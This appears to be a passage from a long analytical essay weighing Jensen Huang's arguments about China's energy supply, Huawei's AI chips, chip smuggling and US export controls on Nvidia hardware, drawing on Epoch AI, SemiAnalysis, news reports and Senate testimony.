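Huang's argument is stronger here. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, though Rubin will widen the gap to more than fivefold. Bandwidth also adds up across chips, and a CloudMatrix has 2.1 times as much in total as the Nvidia system. Communication between chips is harder to scale. Huawei's newer SuperPoD will link up to 8,192 chips, but they cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, and congestion may slow traffic between distant chips. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive, but sees too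 little evidence from real workloads to assume it makes up for the weaker chips.

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, provides the strongest demonstration that Chinese companies can train a large model on many weak chips. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically feasible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days, probably on chips weaker than the 910C. However, LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

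China has larger domestic clusters too. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, describes the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which has 100,000 Chinese-made processor cards. It could reportedly serve 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. If so, one to two million such cards could meet the whole country's present demand, which would favour Huang's argument, although demand is growing fast. The number of cards does not show how powerful the cluster is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the compute McGuire attributed to xAI's Memphis data centre the year before.

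Huang's "4x, 10x" was a fair estimate of how many chips China would need. Cunningham calculates that one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends when running a model, and eight to ten when training one. A company can make up that difference for one project by using more chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, which is the kind of project Huang described. But the project would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China would need 24 to 59 million Ascends to match Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at four to ten Ascends for each Nvidia chip.

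Huang did not think China had to match Nvidia's output. Patel was worried about models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, and Huang said China already had more than enough compute to train one. Patel replied that there is no threshold, because more compute lets a country reach a given capability sooner and run more copies of the model. Training times support Patel's argument. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, so a lab with slower chips can try fewer ideas before it commits to one.

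### Why companies still want Nvidia chips

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) responded to the interview by asking why anyone pays so much for Nvidia's chips if weaker ones will do. He noted that Nvidia was making up to $120 billion a year in profit. Huang could answer that American customers are short of power and pay for efficiency, but that does not explain why Chinese companies with plenty of power want the same chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's chips were easier to program and had better software, and that customers who could not buy them would take what was available. This explains Huawei's sales, but Huang is also conceding that Chinese companies lose something by switching.

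Smith also pointed out that Huang said Chinese researchers devise clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute", soon after insisting that they had plenty. Huang reasonably argued that better methods can improve performance tenfold while transistors improve by about 25 percent a year. But these gains come from research rather than extra electricity, and American labs can use them too. Western researchers have already adopted some of DeepSeek's published techniques.

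Chinese developers mostly blame chips. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said "the primary bottleneck is chip-manufacturing capacity", and Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, said the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the top American labs within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said serving existing customers used up most of his team's resources. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these remarks in an article that JL reposted as *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips*. It also reported that DeepSeek had tried Huawei and other Chinese chips while developing a new model, found the results unacceptable, and turned to Nvidia for some of the training. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named access to compute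 as its biggest constraint in a December 2025 technical paper.

Huang greatly exaggerated the American lead when he told Patel that the United States has "100x more" compute than anywhere else. At that ratio, using ten times as many weak chips would not bring China close to closing the gap. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Google alone has about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

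China still has a much larger share of the world's compute than Huawei's chips alone would provide. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented.

### Why Chinese models are so close

Chinese models lag much less than Chinese chips. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. It estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind.

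The narrow gap in models can't be credited to electricity, because many Chinese models still depend on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs train largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis study (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Horinger, Huawei gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. If Nvidia's chips do twice as much computing per watt, 1.5 GW of them would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, well above Huawei's entire output for 2026.

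Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it shipped them. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for ordinary machines. The Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest, and the 1.5 GW figure relies partly on SemiAnalysis's private data, so the exact total is uncertain. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which is generally legal and uses no Chinese electricity.

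Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has also helped. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Efficient design is another factor. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 104 billion for each token. This takes about a twenty-seventh of the calculation that using them all would require.

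## Nvidia's interest in selling to China, and how critics read Huang

Nvidia could earn tens of billions of dollars a year in China, so Huang has a financial reason to argue against export controls. But his energy argument does little to justify chip sales, because if China has plenty of power but too few chips, selling it chips would relieve its shortage. His case for sales depends on a separate claim that Chinese developers should keep building on American chips and software.

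### What Nvidia has at stake

Before the controls tightened, between a fifth and a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from China. A blog post on allenarch.dev puts the share at 21.4 percent for the financial year that ended in January 2023.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license even for the weakened H20. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion of unsold stock. It eventually took a $4.5 billion charge, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. Huang responded by calling China "a springboard to global success".

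He usually describes the damage in terms of market share. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50, and by October he said it had fallen to zero. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea." But American policy caused only part of the fall. In August, Washington agreed to license H20 sales again in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, and Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies not to buy. The zero figure also leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

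Nvidia has prospered anyway. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its licensed data-centre sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. China's old share, a fifth, would be $23 billion, so regaining it could be worth roughly $20 billion a quarter. That is an upper estimate for now, because Nvidia already sells nearly every AI chip it can make, and many sales to China would replace sales elsewhere. Nvidia has more at stake in the longer term, when supply catches up with demand and Huawei may be a serious competitor.

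### Export decisions from the London interview to the Senate hearing

The London interview came at a bad moment for Nvidia. Days earlier, the White House had said it was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China, and Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had hinted China could have them only once they were out of date.

Huang got part of what he wanted five weeks later, on 8 December 2025, when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the arrangement required Nvidia to bring the chips into the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff before sending them on to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington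 approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. By July, American officials were licensing more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that month that the quantity was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August the Chinese government began granting import licenses one at a time. Each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 were sitting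 in Hong Kong.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later, a new American rule came into force, aimed at Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is very small for an AI data centre. Exporters also need a license to send advanced AI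 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, ten days before he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He told the committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first acknowledgement that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China.

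Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This assurance is narrow because it covers only what Nvidia believed, and a company that does not look closely at its customers may not suspect diversion. Huang also announced a new chief compliance officer and described software for detecting smuggled chips, but said no company could stop smuggling alone. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of endangering national security for years to raise Nvidia's profits, according to Hendrix's transcript.

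### How people read Huang's remarks

Many of Huang's critics think he is just lobbying to sell chips. After the Dwarkesh Patel interview in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote that Huang's campaign against export controls was "simply all about Nvidia selling more chips worldwide". Miessler wrote in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips* that Huang missed the danger only because seeing it would be bad for business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many such reactions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and judged them only slightly too harsh.

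Huang was certainly lobbying, and Reuters reported that the January 2026 licensing change followed months of it. But lobbying doesn't fully explain the London interview, since telling Washington that China is about to win could just as easily lead to tighter controls.

The remark about "50 new regulations" also fits a campaign against state AI laws. On the day of his CSIS talk in December 2025, Huang told reporters at the Capitol that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that he preferred a federal rule. Nvidia's interest is indirect, because state laws mostly bind its customers, the companies that build and use AI models. This could explain his complaint about regulations in London, but not what he said there about electricity.

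A more generous reading is that Huang was sincerely worried about American power supply. He said much the same to audiences with no say over chip exports, and kept saying it after the H200 decision. He was already talking about energy a week before the *Financial Times* interview, when he said he was "so grateful that President Trump is pro-energy", according to Gizmodo. Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms* (2025) reported that at CSIS he again urged the United States to expand its energy supply. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, noted Huang's vested interest but thought his claim might still be valid, partly because of China's energy.

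Huang may be sincere in this warning, but it also serves Nvidia. Nolan mentions that Microsoft had GPUs "sitting in inventory" because it could not find enough power for them. Customers who lack power will eventually buy fewer chips, so Nvidia would gain from more American power plants even if it never sold another chip in China.

Others think he exaggerates China's progress. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appear above, rejected Huang's September 2025 podcast remark that China is "nanoseconds behind." On chipmaking, the evidence strongly supports McGuire. The phrase is less clearly wrong about AI models, since the best Chinese ones are only months behind.

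Chinese state media have also found the energy argument useful. Xinhua's report on America's "power bottleneck" used Huang's estimate of the revenue that data centres lose through delays. An American chief executive is a convenient source for the view that the United States is holding itself back. Xinhua's use of his figures doesn't make them less accurate, but a reader of the report would learn more about America's shortage of power than about China's shortage of chips.

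The critics also have interests in the debate. McGuire worked on technology and national security at the State Department and at the National Security Council under President Biden, when the government was building the controls he now defends. Anthropic, which supports strict controls, competes with Chinese AI companies that want more chips. The Internet Governance Project (2026) names a memory chipmaker as a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls. Mowshowitz, by contrast, owns Nvidia shares, so he might profit from the sales he opposes.

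Huang's financial motive makes his word weaker evidence, because he would have a reason to say that export controls are futile whether or not they were. It doesn't make his claim false. China generates far more electricity than the United States, which anyone can check without trusting Huang. His claim that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a year did not hold up when checked. Motive also affects what a speaker leaves out, and in London Huang apparently did not dwell on how few chips China can make. His admission about smuggling deserves more weight than most of what he says about China, because it was awkward for Nvidia. McGuire's forecasts need checking too, and Epoch AI's later estimates broadly confirm them.

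### Does China's energy favour selling it chips?

If China has ample power but lacks chips, as the evidence on Huawei's production suggests, it can use each Nvidia chip almost as soon as it arrives. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, made this point on X after Huang told Patel about China's fully powered, empty data centres. "Imagine if China had the chips!" he wrote, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. He thought Huang had unintentionally made the case for export controls. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, had made a similar argument when Trump approved H200 exports. He warned that China's strengths in engineering and electricity made the exports "possibly decisive in the AI race", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

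Sales of H200s could add substantially to China's computing power. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates about as fast, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong equal roughly two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. If ten companies each received their full 100,000, the million chips would provide more computing power than Huawei's output for the year. Each H200 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling, so the Hong Kong stock would need about 0.84 GW. At its 2024 pace, China adds that much generating capacity in less than a day.

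If Huang is right that power can already replace good chips, export controls would achieve little. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor, made a version of this argument in Fortune (2025). He thinks advanced chips mainly make AI cheaper and that China can save money in other ways, including on energy. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that China did not need H200s to compete because it already had surplus compute. It also cited Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that power was a bigger bottleneck than chips. But Nadella was describing Microsoft's difficulties in America, and a power shortage in America does not show that China has enough chips.

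Even if Kumar and ITIF were right, China would need Nvidia less, so sales would do less harm to American security but also give the United States less influence over China. The energy argument cannot reconcile Huang's claim that China can manage without Nvidia's chips with his claim that it matters a great deal whether China buys them.

Huang could argue that American companies short of power have no use for more chips, so selling the surplus to China would not hurt them. That might be true of some chips at some moments, but the sale would still give China compute that it could run before the United States could.

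### Keeping developers on American technology

The argument about developers could reconcile Huang's two claims. According to Just Security's account of it, companies with expertise in CUDA, Nvidia's software, tend to stay with it, so further investment in AI is more likely to go to American technology. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he told Patel that if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei chips, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He fears that other countries would then buy Huawei chips because popular open models ran best on them. In his Senate testimony, too, the first principle he gave was that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology", and he did not mention electricity.

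Energy plays a small part in this argument. The provincial discounts already reward companies for choosing Chinese chips, and if American controls also remove the main alternative, Chinese developers have a strong reason to learn Huawei's software. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* lists the CUDA argument for sales alongside another, that selling Nvidia chips in China would take customers from Huawei and slow its progress.

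The best objection to this comes from IFP, a think tank that favours export controls. Responding to an earlier proposal to sell China a weakened Blackwell chip, IFP argued that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. It also argued that if Nvidia ever did threaten Huawei's sales, Beijing could create demand for Chinese chips. Events in 2026 supported both points. Huawei raised its prices because supply was short, and Beijing held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted.

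Huang's best reply is that Huawei's shortage may ease in the 2030s, and by then a generation of Chinese engineers could have years of experience with Huawei's chips. Software habits last, and Huang told Patel that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work. Even Wildeford called this Huang's strongest argument, pointing to the x86 and Arm chip designs, which have dominated computing for decades.

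But Wildeford thought the point weakened Huang's case, because developers already depend on CUDA and China would build its own alternatives whatever Nvidia sold. DeepSeek's experience supports the claim about dependence, since it went back to Nvidia for some training after years of export controls. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, so switching is manageable for a company with enough engineers, and AI that writes code should make it easier.

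The reply also depends on Beijing. To keep Chinese developers using CUDA, Nvidia would have to keep selling them enough chips to build with. The Chinese government has shown that it will limit those sales even when Washington allows them and its own companies are short of compute. It can let in enough Nvidia chips to ease the shortage and still steer developers towards Huawei. The United States would then give up some of its lead in compute while doing little to keep Chinese developers on CUDA.
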